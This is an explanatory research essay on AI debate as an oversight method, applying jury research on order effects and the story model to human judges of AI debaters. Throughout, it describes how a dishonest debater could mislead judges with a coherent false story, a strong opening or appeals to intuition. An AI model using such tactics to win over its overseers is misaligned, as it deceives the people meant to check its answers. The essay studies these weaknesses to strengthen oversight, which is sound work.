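The biased judge ends up about 66% sure of A only because A spoke first. If B had opened with speeches of the same strength, the judge would have been 66% sure of B. A longer debate widens the gap between the two judges. With three speeches each, the biased judge would finish at about 3 to 1, or 75% sure, while the unbiased judge would still be at even odds. These figures assume that the tilt stays the same, but Carlson and Russo found that it grows with confidence.

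The better case can still win before a biased judge. Suppose B is right, and each of B's speeches is worth 3 while each of A's is worth 2. An unbiased judge would end at 2.25 to 1 for B. The biased judge also decides for B, at 1.8 to 1 if A speaks first and 4.4 to 1 if B does, so the bias here changes only how sure the judge is. Bias is most likely to change the verdict when the two sides are close.

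DeKay points out that distortion may do little harm when early information is usually reliable, because the first impression is then usually right. We can't safely assume that early information in AI debate is usually reliable. If a strong opening made judges discount the replies, training would reward a dishonest debater for opening strongly.

Jury research predicts that debate judges will stick to their early leanings more than the arguments justify, and that their confidence will rise whether or not those leanings are right. It would suggest distortion if judges kept wrong answers as often as right ones, or if their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Persistence and rising confidence alone don't prove distortion, because an unbiased judge will often stay with an answer that the evidence supports and can reasonably become more confident after learning more.

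### Do wrong answers survive as well as right ones?

Judges do not make up their minds early and bend later arguments to fit. The table shows the proportion of judges who changed their answers, calculated from the published results. "General view" means the judge's opinion on the broad topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, not on the specific question debated.

| Judges | Debate: wrong at first, then right | Debate: right at first, then wrong | Consultancy: wrong at first, then right | Consultancy: right at first, then wrong |
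|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 43% | 13% | 42% | 36% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 46% | 17% | 49% | 25% |
| Carro and colleagues, correct general view | 33% | 7% | 53% | 38% |
| Carro and colleagues, mistaken general view | 36% | 22% | 30% | 58% |

In all four groups, debate corrected wrong answers more often than it overturned right ones. If judges had reinterpreted everything to suit their first answer, the two rates would have been about the same, so the strength of the arguments evidently mattered. Even so, more than half of the judges who began with the wrong answer still held it after reading an honest debater's full case.

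The opponent in debate helped judges keep right answers but not correct wrong ones. Across all the COVID-19 sessions, judges abandoned 15% of their right answers after debate and 31% after consultancy, while they corrected 45% of their wrong answers after debate and 46% after consultancy. Carro and colleagues' results follow the same pattern.

Beliefs held before the debate were also easier to change than research on pretrial publicity might suggest. The Rahman judges were selected for having mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, but when their only adviser argued against their first answer, they changed it in about 60% of sessions (75% when it was wrong and 51% when it was right). In debates, where one side always supported the judge's first answer, only 26% changed. So these judges were not especially stubborn, and usually kept their first answer only when someone argued for it.

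There is also no sign that a mistaken general view made errors harder to correct. In Carro and colleagues' debates, sceptics, whose general view was mistaken, corrected 13 of their 36 wrong answers (36%), and judges with mainstream views corrected 6 of 18 (33%). The sceptics' accuracy rose much more (from 20% to 44%, compared with 62% to 70% for the other judges), but only because they had more mistakes to correct.

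Neither study is a severe test. The sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges before the debate (62% against 64%), so their general outlook can't have influenced their answers to the specific questions much. The groups in the other study were small. On this evidence, the prediction that prior beliefs will block correction has failed where researchers have tested it, but they have not tested it on beliefs that people really care about.

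### Could the corrections be regression to the mean?

The judges in Carro and colleagues' study did worse than chance before the debate, so some of their improvement may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a better one.

We can estimate how much of the improvement comes from regression. After the debate, 20.7% of the 92 judges had moved from wrong to right and 4.4% from right to wrong, so 23 judges, or a quarter, changed their answers. If these changes had nothing to do with the truth, a quarter of the 54 judges who were wrong at first would have become right and a quarter of the 38 who were right would have become wrong, for a net gain of four correct answers. The actual gain was 15, so by this estimate regression explains about a quarter of the improvement.

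The estimate may be too low. Some of the judges who were right at the start may have known the answer and would have kept it under any conditions, whereas those who were wrong included everyone who guessed badly. To allow for this, researchers would need a group that answers twice with no debate in between, which this study did not have. The consultancy group is the closest substitute, and its right answers were no more stable than its wrong ones.

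Regression explains the COVID-19 results much less well. Those judges started at 63% accuracy, well above chance, and rose to 70%. If they had changed the same number of answers at random, their accuracy would have fallen to about 56%. Together, the two studies make it hard to believe that the corrections are only a statistical artefact.

### Does confidence rise whether or not the judge is right?

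The evidence supports this half of the prediction better. In Carro and colleagues' debates, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100. Judges with a mistaken general view finished slightly more confident than the others, at 70 against 66, although only 44% of them were right, compared with 70% of the others. Rahman and colleagues looked at judges who were wrong both before and after a debate or consultancy. Among those with mainstream views, confidence in the wrong answer rose by about 20 points after a consultancy and about 10 points after a debate, even though the debate judges had just read an argument for the correct answer.

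Hearing an opponent seems to limit how much confidence judges gain. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy judges, who heard only one side, gained 16 points of confidence without becoming more accurate, while debate judges gained 10. This can happen without distortion, since a judge who hears only one side has no opposing argument to discount. One-sided advice probably inflates confidence more than biased reading does. Even without an adviser, people in a study by Recchia and colleagues (2026) became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing their own research, including when the answers were wrong.

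Judges' confidence after a debate still somewhat predicts whether they are right. Carro and colleagues pooled the answers of judges who worked alone with the answers that deliberating judges gave before any discussion. Overall, 61% of these answers were right, compared with 75% among judges who put their confidence at 85 or higher. A developer could therefore reasonably give more weight to confident verdicts, as long as they don't treat a confidence of 85 as an 85% chance of being correct.

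Rahman and colleagues measured the mismatch with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the truth (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it isn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancies, considerably worse. Overconfidence was greatest among judges who said they were more than 80% sure.

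Carlson and Russo found that distortion grows with confidence, so we would expect confident judges to be harder to correct. This was true in the COVID-19 debates, where judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it 62% of the time if their confidence was low, 50% if it was moderate, and 33% if it was high. However, the low-confidence group has only 13 sessions, and even an unbiased person needs stronger evidence to give up an answer they are surer of. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained more from debate, but the difference was only about four percentage points and could easily be chance.

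### Leanings that form during the debate

All these results concern answers that judges gave before the debate started. Much of the jury research is about leanings that develop while the evidence is coming in. The two online studies can't detect such a leaning because they asked for opinions only before and after the debate. In their data, a judge who started with no opinion, was won over by the first speech and discounted everything afterwards would look the same as one who weighed all six speeches fairly.

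Michael and colleagues recorded the data needed to answer this question. Their judges gave a probability at the start and again in every round. Nearly all started close to 50%, so any strong leaning must have formed during the debate.

The researchers used these probabilities to study calibration, or how well the judges' confidence matched their accuracy. When judges of human debates were less than 90% sure, they tended to be right more often than their probabilities implied. We would expect the opposite from the biased judge in the example, who becomes 66% or 75% sure after hearing perfectly balanced arguments. Above 90%, the judges were overconfident, which fits distortion. In human consultancies, judges were overconfident at lower confidence levels too.

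A direct test would look at how each judge's probability changes from one round to the next. If a judge honestly puts A's chances at 70%, the next round should leave that figure unchanged on average, because the 70% should already reflect anything the judge could expect to learn. A judge who bends new arguments to fit would drift upwards instead, to 75% and then 80%. Cautious judges can also drift upwards because they started too low, so researchers would have to check whether judges who lean the wrong way drift further from the truth. The debates were short, and judges could stop as soon as they felt sure, which leaves few long sequences to study.

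An even better test would use the control group from jury research. People who have not followed the debate could rate each speech separately, and researchers could compare their ratings with those of judges who already have a favourite. None of the debate experiments described here did this, so the claim that debate judges distort later speeches to fit an early leaning remains untested.

Michael and colleagues' analysis of mistakes suggests that some judges decided too soon, though not necessarily because they distorted later arguments. Those who stopped after a single round never asked for later arguments, so they had none to misread. In 38% of the roughly 25 mistaken verdicts after human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Either distortion or careless reading could explain this.

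## Does it matter who speaks first?

If judges settle on a favourite early and interpret later speeches to fit, the debater who speaks first should have an advantage. Psychologists call it primacy when what people hear first influences them more, and recency when what they hear last does. Mock-trial experiments have found both, though recency more often. Liu and colleagues found that the first speaker had a large advantage with human debate judges, but their result rests on only four stories.

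When Lawson (1968) reviewed the evidence for lawyers in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, experiments had already shown that primacy, an advantage for the side that speaks first, occurs only under certain conditions. Persuasion researchers had earlier expected it almost everywhere.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to specify those conditions in 1992 with their belief-adjustment model. In this model, a belief is a number between 0 and 1 that moves with each new item of evidence. When someone is judging whether a claim is true, the rule in its simplest form is

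S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k × s_k

where S_k is the belief after item k, and s_k is the strength of that item, from −1 (entirely unfavourable) to 1 (entirely favourable). The weight w_k depends on what the person already believes. It equals S_{k−1} for an unfavourable item and 1 − S_{k−1} for a favourable one. (The full model also has constants for how sensitive the person is to each kind of evidence, which are set to 1 here.) Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect. The more strongly people believe something, the more bad news lowers their belief and the less good news raises it.

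Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that debater A is right. A makes an argument of strength 0.4, which moves the judge 40% of the way from 0.5 to 1, to 0.7. B's equally strong argument then cuts that by 40%, to 0.42. If B goes first, the judge falls to 0.3 and A's argument raises that to 0.58, so the second speaker ends up ahead in either order.

The gap between the two orders is always the product of the two arguments' strengths, here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, whatever the judge believed at the start. Order therefore matters most when both sides argue well. Two arguments of strength 0.1 would produce a gap of only 0.01. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that fit this pattern. When the evidence conflicted, participants gave more weight to what they saw last. This recency effect was larger when the items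 were further apart in value, and it persisted after participants had been trained in the task.

Longer debates don't make the advantage much bigger. If A and B alternate for three speeches each, all of strength 0.4, the judge ends at 0.38, and more rounds would never lower that below 0.375. But predecisional distortion can build up with every round.

These calculations assume that people update after every item, as they must if someone keeps asking for their opinion. When people judge only once, at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn suggest that they may form an impression from the earliest evidence and then make a single adjustment for everything else. This produces primacy, because the earliest evidence gets extra weight. But people can only do this if the material is short and simple enough to hold in mind. With longer or more complicated material, they update as they go even if nobody asks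 them to, and the model again predicts recency.

### What happens in mock trials

American federal rules let the prosecution speak last in a criminal trial, while German law gives the defendant the last word. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) tested whether the order could matter. In the larger of its two experiments, 332 people read twelve items of evidence about an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. They could read each item only once. Some read the incriminating evidence first, some the exonerating evidence first, and some a mixture. Halfway through, about half also had to say which verdict they leaned towards.

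| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Convicted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first, exonerating last | 61% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 45% |
| Exonerating first, incriminating last | 12% | 58% |

The group most inclined to convict at the halfway point was the least likely to convict at the end. People who were not asked which way they were leaning showed a similar pattern, with conviction rates of 28%, 41% and 55%. The other experiment, with 221 people, had results in the same direction, although its difference in verdicts could have been due to chance.

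Engel and colleagues also found coherence shifts like those in Holyoak and Simon's libel case, and the shifts were about the same size whatever the order. So reinterpreting evidence to fit a verdict doesn't necessarily favour the first speaker, because a judge's preferred verdict can change late in the case.

Legal experience does not seem to protect against recency. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 trial judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. One half of each summary pointed to guilt and the other to innocence. The half that came last had more influence on ratings of guilt, and the researchers found no clear difference between the professions. Participants read the summaries at home, so nobody could check that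 they read the halves in order, but a follow-up laboratory study also found recency.

Older experiments conflict more. Engel and colleagues review several of them:

- Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) varied which side went first and whether each side built up from weak arguments to strong ones or the reverse. Recency was significant in three of the four conditions.
- Stone (1969) had mock jurors read one side's case, mark a tentative verdict, read the other side's case and mark another, before a final plea from the prosecution. The side that went first did better. This counts against Hogarth and Einhorn's model, which predicts recency when people judge step by step.
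- Pennington (1982) found more guilty verdicts when the strongest witness statements came first.
- Costabile and Klein (2005) found that incriminating evidence was more likely to lead to conviction when it came late in the trial.

Sometimes order makes little or no difference. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment by McKenzie and others in which a strong prosecution case followed by a weak defence left the probability of guilt at 0.72, compared with 0.75 in the reverse order. The belief-adjustment model predicts a small gap when one side is weak. In *Combined Anchoring*, a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students, the recommendations of the prosecution and the defence both influenced the students' decisions, but their order made no difference.

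The best evidence that speaking first helps comes from opening statements. Wells, Wrightsman and others (1985) found that the defence was more likely to win an acquittal if it made its opening statement early, especially if it spoke before the prosecution. An early statement could affect how jurors interpret everything they hear afterwards. But Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) found that a long defence opening reduced guilty verdicts only when the prosecution's was brief.

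The evidence is also mixed on whether asking for opinions during the case strengthens recency. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found recency whenever mock jurors rated guilt after each item, but when jurors rated it only at the end, recency appeared only if they had received background information. In the Polish study, rating the first half of a case moved the final rating further towards the second half. Engel and colleagues found no such effect, although they asked only once which way people were leaning.

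### What this predicts for debates

Jury research predicts fairly clearly that the last speaker will have an advantage in debates where the judge reports a probability after every speech. This advantage should be largest when both debaters are persuasive.

On balance, we should expect the last speaker to have a smaller advantage when the judge reads a transcript and decides only once, at the end. A short exchange on an easy subject could favour the first speaker. But debates are meant for questions the judge finds difficult, and most mock jurors who reach a single verdict on conflicting evidence still give more weight to what they heard last. Being able to reread the transcript may also reduce the last speaker's advantage, since Costabile and Klein's results suggest that jurors gave late evidence more weight partly because they remembered it better.

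### The first-speaker advantage in the detective debates

Liu and colleagues found the reverse of that prediction. Over the whole experiment, the side that spoke first won about 61% of the verdicts. Judges could reopen earlier speeches and gave one verdict at the end. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the four debates without rhetorical devices, the figures were 75% and 32%.

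Liu and colleagues never showed the same debate in both orders. The debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. One pair of stories may simply have been easier, which could explain some or all of the gap between 63% and 41%, even though it looks like strong primacy.

| Story | First speaker accused | Website readers' guilty votes (culprit, rival) | Debate judges who were right | AI models that were right, out of six |
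|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | The culprit | 1,463, 289 | 72% | 3 |
| Necklace | The culprit | 1,040, 913 | 66% | 2 |
| Trophy | The innocent rival | 1,161, 190 | 51% | 5 |
| Briefcase | The innocent rival | 830, 594 | 29% | 3 |

The percentages in the table are for judges who explained their verdicts, and the AI models judged the versions without rhetorical devices. If order had no effect and the two stories that open with the culprit's accuser were chosen at random, they would be the two with the highest accuracy one time in six. Liu and colleagues report odds of less than one in a thousand, but their calculation treats the result as 369 separate tests of speaking order, when the order varied only between four stories. Their finding about rhetorical devices doesn't have this problem, because they gave the devices to each side in turn within every story.

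The other columns offer some evidence that order mattered. Readers of the full stories found the trophy mystery about as easy as the quarterback one, yet debate judges did much worse on the trophy. Readers were divided over both the necklace and the briefcase, but judges did far better on the necklace. In both pairs, judges were more accurate in the debate where the correct side spoke first. The AI models did not find those two debates easier either. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. However, a debate can be harder than the story it comes from, and the AI models may have position biases of their own.

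The researchers could have properly tested the effect of speaking order by swapping the two sides' speeches. This would have required little or no rewriting, because the scripted speeches never responded to the opponent's actual words. The result is weak evidence against recency in transcripts judged at the end, and the prediction for debates judged speech by speech remains untested. An experimenter could test both by randomising the order of the speeches and whether judges give a probability after each one.

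### Simultaneous turns and swapped transcripts

Speaking second in a debate can help in two ways. The speaker can read the opponent's speech before replying, and the judge reads the speaker's own speech later. In an experiment by Insko (1962), which Engel and colleagues also review, order mattered only when one side's statement discussed the opposing evidence and the other's did not. The side that discussed it benefited, whether it came first or second. Some of the apparent advantage of being read later may therefore come from having the chance to reply.

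When debaters write simultaneously, neither can reply to the other within a round, because each has seen only the earlier rounds. Carro and colleagues used this format because earlier work had found that taking turns can bias a judge towards the second speaker. Its drawback is that both debaters can make claims in the final round that nobody will answer, whereas only the last speaker can do so when debaters take turns.

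The judge still has to read one speech before the other, so Carro and colleagues produced two versions of each of their 100 debates, with the speeches in opposite orders. If different judges read the two versions, neither answer benefits on average from its position. In training, a debater that cannot choose its position cannot reliably win because of it, so the error from speech order becomes less systematic and more random.

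Each judge still reads the speeches in a particular order. Suppose the correct side has an argument of strength 0.45, the wrong side has one of strength 0.4, and every judge starts at 0.5 and follows the belief-adjustment model. Judges who read the correct side last end up at 0.615 and choose the right answer, while those who read it first end up at 0.435 and choose the wrong one. If half the judges read each order, neither position has an average advantage, but half the verdicts are wrong even though the correct side had the stronger argument. Averaging the probabilities from one judge in each group gives 0.525, which favours the right answer.

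Comparing average accuracy between the two speaking orders can miss an effect on individual judges. Kassin, Reddy and others (1990) showed mock jurors an ambiguous piece of evidence, with one side's explanation either before or after it. Jurors who enjoy thinking hard were more influenced by an explanation that came before the evidence, while jurors who don't were more influenced by one that came after. If a pool of debate judges contained equal numbers of both kinds, average accuracy could be the same in both orders even though order changed many individual verdicts.

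Swapped transcripts do let researchers measure the average effect. Carro and colleagues' published data include 324 people who read a debate and answered individually. If about half read each order, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about ±11 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the detective debates.

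## Does the side with the better story win?

In mock trials, the side with the better story often wins. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie played students the same evidence about a killing in different orders. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78% of the students convicted, compared with 31% when only the defence's evidence did. Pennington and Hastie explain this with the story model, in which jurors arrange the evidence into a causal story and choose the verdict that fits it best. If debate judges do the same, a debater with a false answer could win by telling a better story. Experiments with debate judges offer only indirect evidence on whether this happens.

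### From evidence to verdict

Evidence at a trial arrives in pieces. Witnesses describe events out of order, some events had no witness, and jurors have to guess at people's motives. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, describe three stages in which jurors deal with this:

1. They build a story, a sequence of events connected by causes and intentions. It combines testimony with what they know about similar events and what they expect a complete story to contain, and they fill any gaps with inferences.
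2. They learn the possible verdicts from the trial judge's instructions, each as a list of requirements, such as an intention to kill.
3. They choose the verdict whose requirements best match the story. If the story doesn't meet all the requirements of any crime beyond reasonable doubt, they should acquit.

The model's distinctive claim is that jurors base the verdict on the story they construct from the evidence rather than on the evidence itself. Two jurors who believe the same witnesses could therefore reach different verdicts because they connected the testimony differently.

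A juror may think of several stories, and Hastie and Pennington's *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996) sets out what makes one acceptable. Suppose a bakery burns down at night and prosecutors accuse the owner of setting the fire for the insurance money, while the defence blames old wiring. The jury hears that the owner had doubled the insurance a month earlier, that the alarm was off that night, that a neighbour saw a van outside at midnight, and that an electrician had warned about the wiring.

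| Criterion | Meaning | In the bakery case |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the evidence the story accounts for | Arson accounts for the insurance, the alarm and the van; the wiring story accounts only for the electrician's warning |
| Coherence: consistency | No contradictions within the story or with evidence the juror believes | A hotel receipt placing the owner in another city at midnight would contradict the arson story |
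| Coherence: plausibility | Fit with what the juror knows about the world | A juror who has known a shopkeeper commit insurance fraud finds arson easier to believe |
| Coherence: completeness | No missing parts, such as a motive | Without evidence that the owner needed money, the arson story lacks a motive |
| Uniqueness | No other coherent story is available | If a dismissed baker could equally well have come in the van, the juror becomes less sure of the owner's guilt |

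Coverage and coherence determine which story the juror accepts and affect how confident the juror is in it. Uniqueness affects only confidence, which also depends on how closely the story matches the verdict.

Jurors differ in which stories they find plausible. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) suggests that this explains why black and white Americans reacted so differently when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995. The defence's story was that a racist detective had planted evidence, and black Americans were more likely to know of police misconduct from their own or their families' experience. This is an interpretation after the event, because Hastie and Pennington had no detailed information about the jurors.

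### The experiments

For *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), Pennington and Hastie interviewed people from jury pools who had watched a re-enacted murder trial. The defendant, Frank Johnson, admitted stabbing Alan Caldwell after a quarrel at a bar, and the jurors had to decide whether this was murder, manslaughter or self-defence. Much depended on whether Caldwell had just attacked Johnson with a razor.

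The jurors recounted the evidence as a story rather than a list of points for and against. Those who chose different verdicts told different stories, but they understood the verdicts in much the same way and used similar standards to match a story to a verdict. Their disagreement therefore seems to have arisen while they were building their stories. However, an interviewer who asks for an explanation may prompt people to produce a story they hadn't needed before.

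The 1988 study avoided this problem by giving participants an unexpected memory test. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes how they read 119 statements from the Johnson case, gave a verdict, and then had to say which statements they had seen. People who convicted recognised more of the statements in the prosecution's story and also "remembered" more statements that followed from that story but had never appeared. People who acquitted made the same kind of error in favour of the defence. Participants had apparently formed stories without being asked to, but they might have picked a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it.

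To test whether stories influence verdicts, Pennington and Hastie varied how easily people could construct a story. They had 130 students listen to a recording of 50 prosecution statements followed by 50 defence statements, and then choose between murder and not guilty. Each side's statements came either in story order (the order in which the events happened) or in witness order (the order in which the original witnesses described them). The percentages below are conviction rates.

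| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

On average, story order raised the conviction rate by about 21 percentage points when the prosecution used it and lowered it by about 25 when the defence did. When both sides used the same order, the conviction rate was similar whichever order they used. A side gained only when it was easier to follow than its opponent. The prosecution always went first, so who spoke first can't explain the differences.

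In *Explaining the Evidence*, Pennington and Hastie (1992) again found that verdicts depended on how easily people could construct a story. People remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, so better recall cannot explain the effect. How easily they could construct a story also changed how strongly information about a witness's credibility influenced them.

Hastie describes an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) in which mock jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defence story than after hearing none. An honest debater who has only a weak story might therefore do better to attack the opponent's story than to offer their own. But a debate judge has to choose one of two answers and, unlike a juror, can't fall back on a presumption of innocence.

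### Judging once or item by item

In two further experiments in the 1992 paper, Pennington and Hastie asked for judgments at different points in the case. People who judged only at the end reasoned as the story model predicts and gave more weight to whether a story was complete. Those who gave an opinion after each block of evidence adjusted their previous one, as in Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. So asking people for a running opinion seems to change how they reason.

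In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) tested how this affects accuracy and order effects. They gave 159 people four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, in a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of killing her sons. Some people judged each item separately, while others judged each side's evidence as a whole. Everyone also estimated how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. Qiao and Lagnado used these estimates to calculate what each person should have concluded under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

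People who judged the evidence item by item reached conclusions close to those their own estimates implied. People who judged it as a whole sometimes strayed further, and when the defence came last, they put the probability of guilt at 0.50 on average, although their estimates implied 0.63. However, judging item by item also led people to favour the side that came last. They put the probability of guilt at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did, while the order made no clear difference to people who judged the evidence as a whole. This is some evidence against the expectation that people who judge a complicated case only once will also favour the last speaker.

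In these experiments, people still gave an opinion on the whole case after every item. A debate judge settling a single factual dispute answers a narrower question, so the results are only a rough guide to what that judge would do.

### Weaknesses of the model

Byrne (1995) points out in *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* that Pennington and Hastie never formally define coherence, completeness or uniqueness, the model's key terms. Because these terms are vague, a researcher who already knows the verdict can often find a reason to call the winning story more coherent. The experiment on story order answers part of this criticism, because Pennington and Hastie predicted its results from the order of the statements, without having to score anyone's story.

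Byrne tried to make coherence precise with a computer program called ECHO, in which statements that explain each other gain strength and statements that contradict each other lose it. Byrne entered the stories of two jurors who had watched the same testimony in the Johnson case, one of whom had acquitted while the other had chosen first-degree murder. For each story, the program favoured the verdict the juror had given. When Byrne added the testimony, the coherence score rose from 0.37 to 0.59 for the acquitting juror's story and from 0.49 to 0.78 for the other juror's. The program accepted all of the defendant's testimony with the first story and rejected almost all of it with the second. The same evidence can therefore make two opposite stories more coherent, and a judge who relies on coherence alone may be confidently wrong.

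A story's coverage of the evidence may affect jurors' confidence less than the model implies. *Evidence coverage and argument skills* (2004) found that the jurors most certain of their verdicts were not those who had used the most evidence. Someone who ignores awkward facts can have a neat story and feel sure of it.

The effect of story order may also be less dependable than the original figures suggest. In the dissertation *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, Reardon found that presenting the defence's case in story order led to more consistent stories in favour of the prosecution among some community members who deliberated, the opposite of what Pennington and Hastie would expect. These community members discussed the case in groups and Pennington and Hastie's students didn't, so it isn't clear whether the people or the discussion made the difference.

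Troop (2023), in *Jury Decision-Making: What's the Story?*, adds that the model explains little about group discussion or jurors' values. Troop also questions whether the story form matters, since a diagram or a computer program could represent the same causes and effects. This matters for AI debate because many questions there have no characters or motives. Pennington and Hastie describe the story as one of several kinds of causal explanation. Another is an engineer's mental picture of a circuit. If they are right, judges of technical debates would still look for a coherent explanation, but story order might have no equivalent there.

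In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington acknowledge that they mainly studied ordinary criminal cases, and not cases that arouse strong prejudice or emotion. Some evidence comes from civil cases. Hastie and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages, and 15 of them relied mainly on a narrative.

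### Why a false account can be the more coherent one

The story model predicts that a coherent false account can beat a true but incomplete one. Suppose the bakery fire was an accident. The owner had raised the insurance after buying a new oven, the alarm was off because it kept sounding by mistake, and the van belonged to a lost delivery driver. The true account needs three unrelated explanations, and the honest debater may not know all of them. The dishonest debater can connect the three facts with a single motive. Hastie and Pennington expect jurors to find a story less convincing when it has gaps or explains them as coincidence, even though real events often involve coincidences.

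Adding details can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to be true. Suppose the arson story requires five things: the owner needed money, raised the insurance to commit fraud, switched off the alarm, came back in the van, and started the fire. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Yet leaving out the motive or the journey would make the story less complete. Hastie and Pennington conclude from their research that jurors give too much weight to consistency and plausibility, and too little to the credibility of the sources and the strength of the chain of inferences.

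The model also suggests that the danger shrinks if the judge rules on one narrow claim at a time. The honest debater could challenge the weakest claim in the arson story, for instance that the owner's van was outside the bakery. The judge would then have to decide only whose van the neighbour saw. A number plate might settle that, and the owner's supposed motive would have little bearing on it.

Debates could narrow in this way if the debaters follow Irving and colleagues' idea of criticising each other until they reach something the judge can check:

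1. One debater gives an answer and the main claims that support it.
2. The opponent accepts some of these claims and disputes one.
3. The first debater supports the disputed claim with more specific ones.
4. The opponent again chooses one to dispute, and they continue until they reach a claim that the judge can check.

At the end of the debate, the judge decides on a single factual claim and doesn't have to compare two complete accounts. Coverage and completeness hardly matter for such a claim, so a debater gains less from telling a good story.

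This depends on the final claim deciding the question. If the owner could have come by taxi, disproving the claim about the van does not disprove arson. The opponent must also be able to find the faulty claim, which may be impossible when an argument is too long to check. A dishonest debater could also pick a point on which the honest side made a harmless mistake, then treat winning it as winning the debate.

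Breaking up the evidence also has possible drawbacks. Pennington and Hastie stress that the meaning of one statement often depends on others. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) describes a study in which mock jurors' decisions were more in line with the evidence when they received it as a chronological narrative than when they received it separated by legal issue. Stories can help people understand a case, so a debate that narrows too early could remove context the judge needs. Qiao and Lagnado's results suggest another drawback, since a judge who gives a new opinion after each point may favour whoever spoke last.

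### Quotations, mistakes and disputed points

Michael and colleagues' New York debates offer some evidence on both predictions. Judges were less accurate after consultancies than after debates, even though consultants quoted more of the hidden story than debaters did. This was partly because consultancies ran longer, but consultants also quoted more in each round, averaging 402 characters of new quoted text compared with 362 for the two debaters together.

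The lower accuracy fits the story model, in which verdicts depend on how people organise evidence as well as how much they have. A consultant can use genuine quotations to support a false account, and the judge hears no competing one. Under the story model, judges should also be more confident when they hear only one account, as they were in Carro and colleagues' study. Michael and colleagues explain the quotations more simply: consultants have to quote more because judges have little reason to trust their unsupported claims. In a debate, even a claim without a quotation becomes more believable when the opponent fails to refute it.

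The researchers also sorted judges' mistakes by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Their percentages correspond to about 24 mistaken verdicts after debates and 25 after consultancies.

| What went wrong | Mistaken debates | Mistaken consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side failed to present important evidence when it was needed | 46% | 20% |
| The dishonest side appealed to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
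| One side did not respond to the other | 21% | 0% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

In the debates that judges got wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater's case was missing something, as we would expect if true but incomplete accounts tend to lose. In more than a quarter of these debates, the dishonest debater appealed to something the judge already found intuitive, much as a plausible story does. Rhetoric and style played a part in only about two debates. If story quality misled these judges, it probably did so by making the wrong answer seem reasonable.

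But Michael and colleagues sorted only the mistaken verdicts. Honest debaters may have left out evidence just as often when they won, in which case the omissions would not explain the losses. The researchers also did not rate how coherent each side's account was. The results are compatible with the first prediction but do not test it.

The evidence that narrow disputes help is weaker still. In about five of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the debaters did not engage with each other's arguments, leaving the judge to choose between two separate cases. Judges also rated GPT-4 lower than the human debaters for responding to its opponent (1.6 against 2.5 out of 5). This may be why judges in the GPT-4 debates gained nothing from hearing an opponent, although GPT-4's sparse quotations and weak defence of wrong answers could also explain it. Even when debaters respond to each other, they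 may keep arguing about several points at once, and Michael and colleagues did not record how often a debate narrowed to a single point.

### What judges said about physical evidence

In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, 242 judges chose to explain their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity. Motives make a story coherent, while judges can often check a physical clue without knowing the rest of the story. The difference is what we would expect if judges do better when they concentrate on specific facts.

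The link between mentioning physical evidence and reaching the correct verdict may have other causes. People usually explain a verdict with the best reason on the side they chose. If the physical evidence mostly pointed to the real culprit, judges who had already picked the culprit would be more likely to mention it, whatever had persuaded them. The mysteries also differed greatly in difficulty. If the easier ones had more physical clues, judges would tend to mention clues more often when they were right, even if paying attention to clues helped nobody. About a third of the judges gave no explanation, so those who did may not be typical. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show that directing judges' attention to physical evidence would make them more accurate.

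### An experiment that would settle it

None of the debate experiments described here varied story order. Liu and colleagues came closest to having suitable material, because they controlled how each side described the scene. But they used the same opening speeches in every version of a debate, so their results cannot show what effect a better-organised story would have had.

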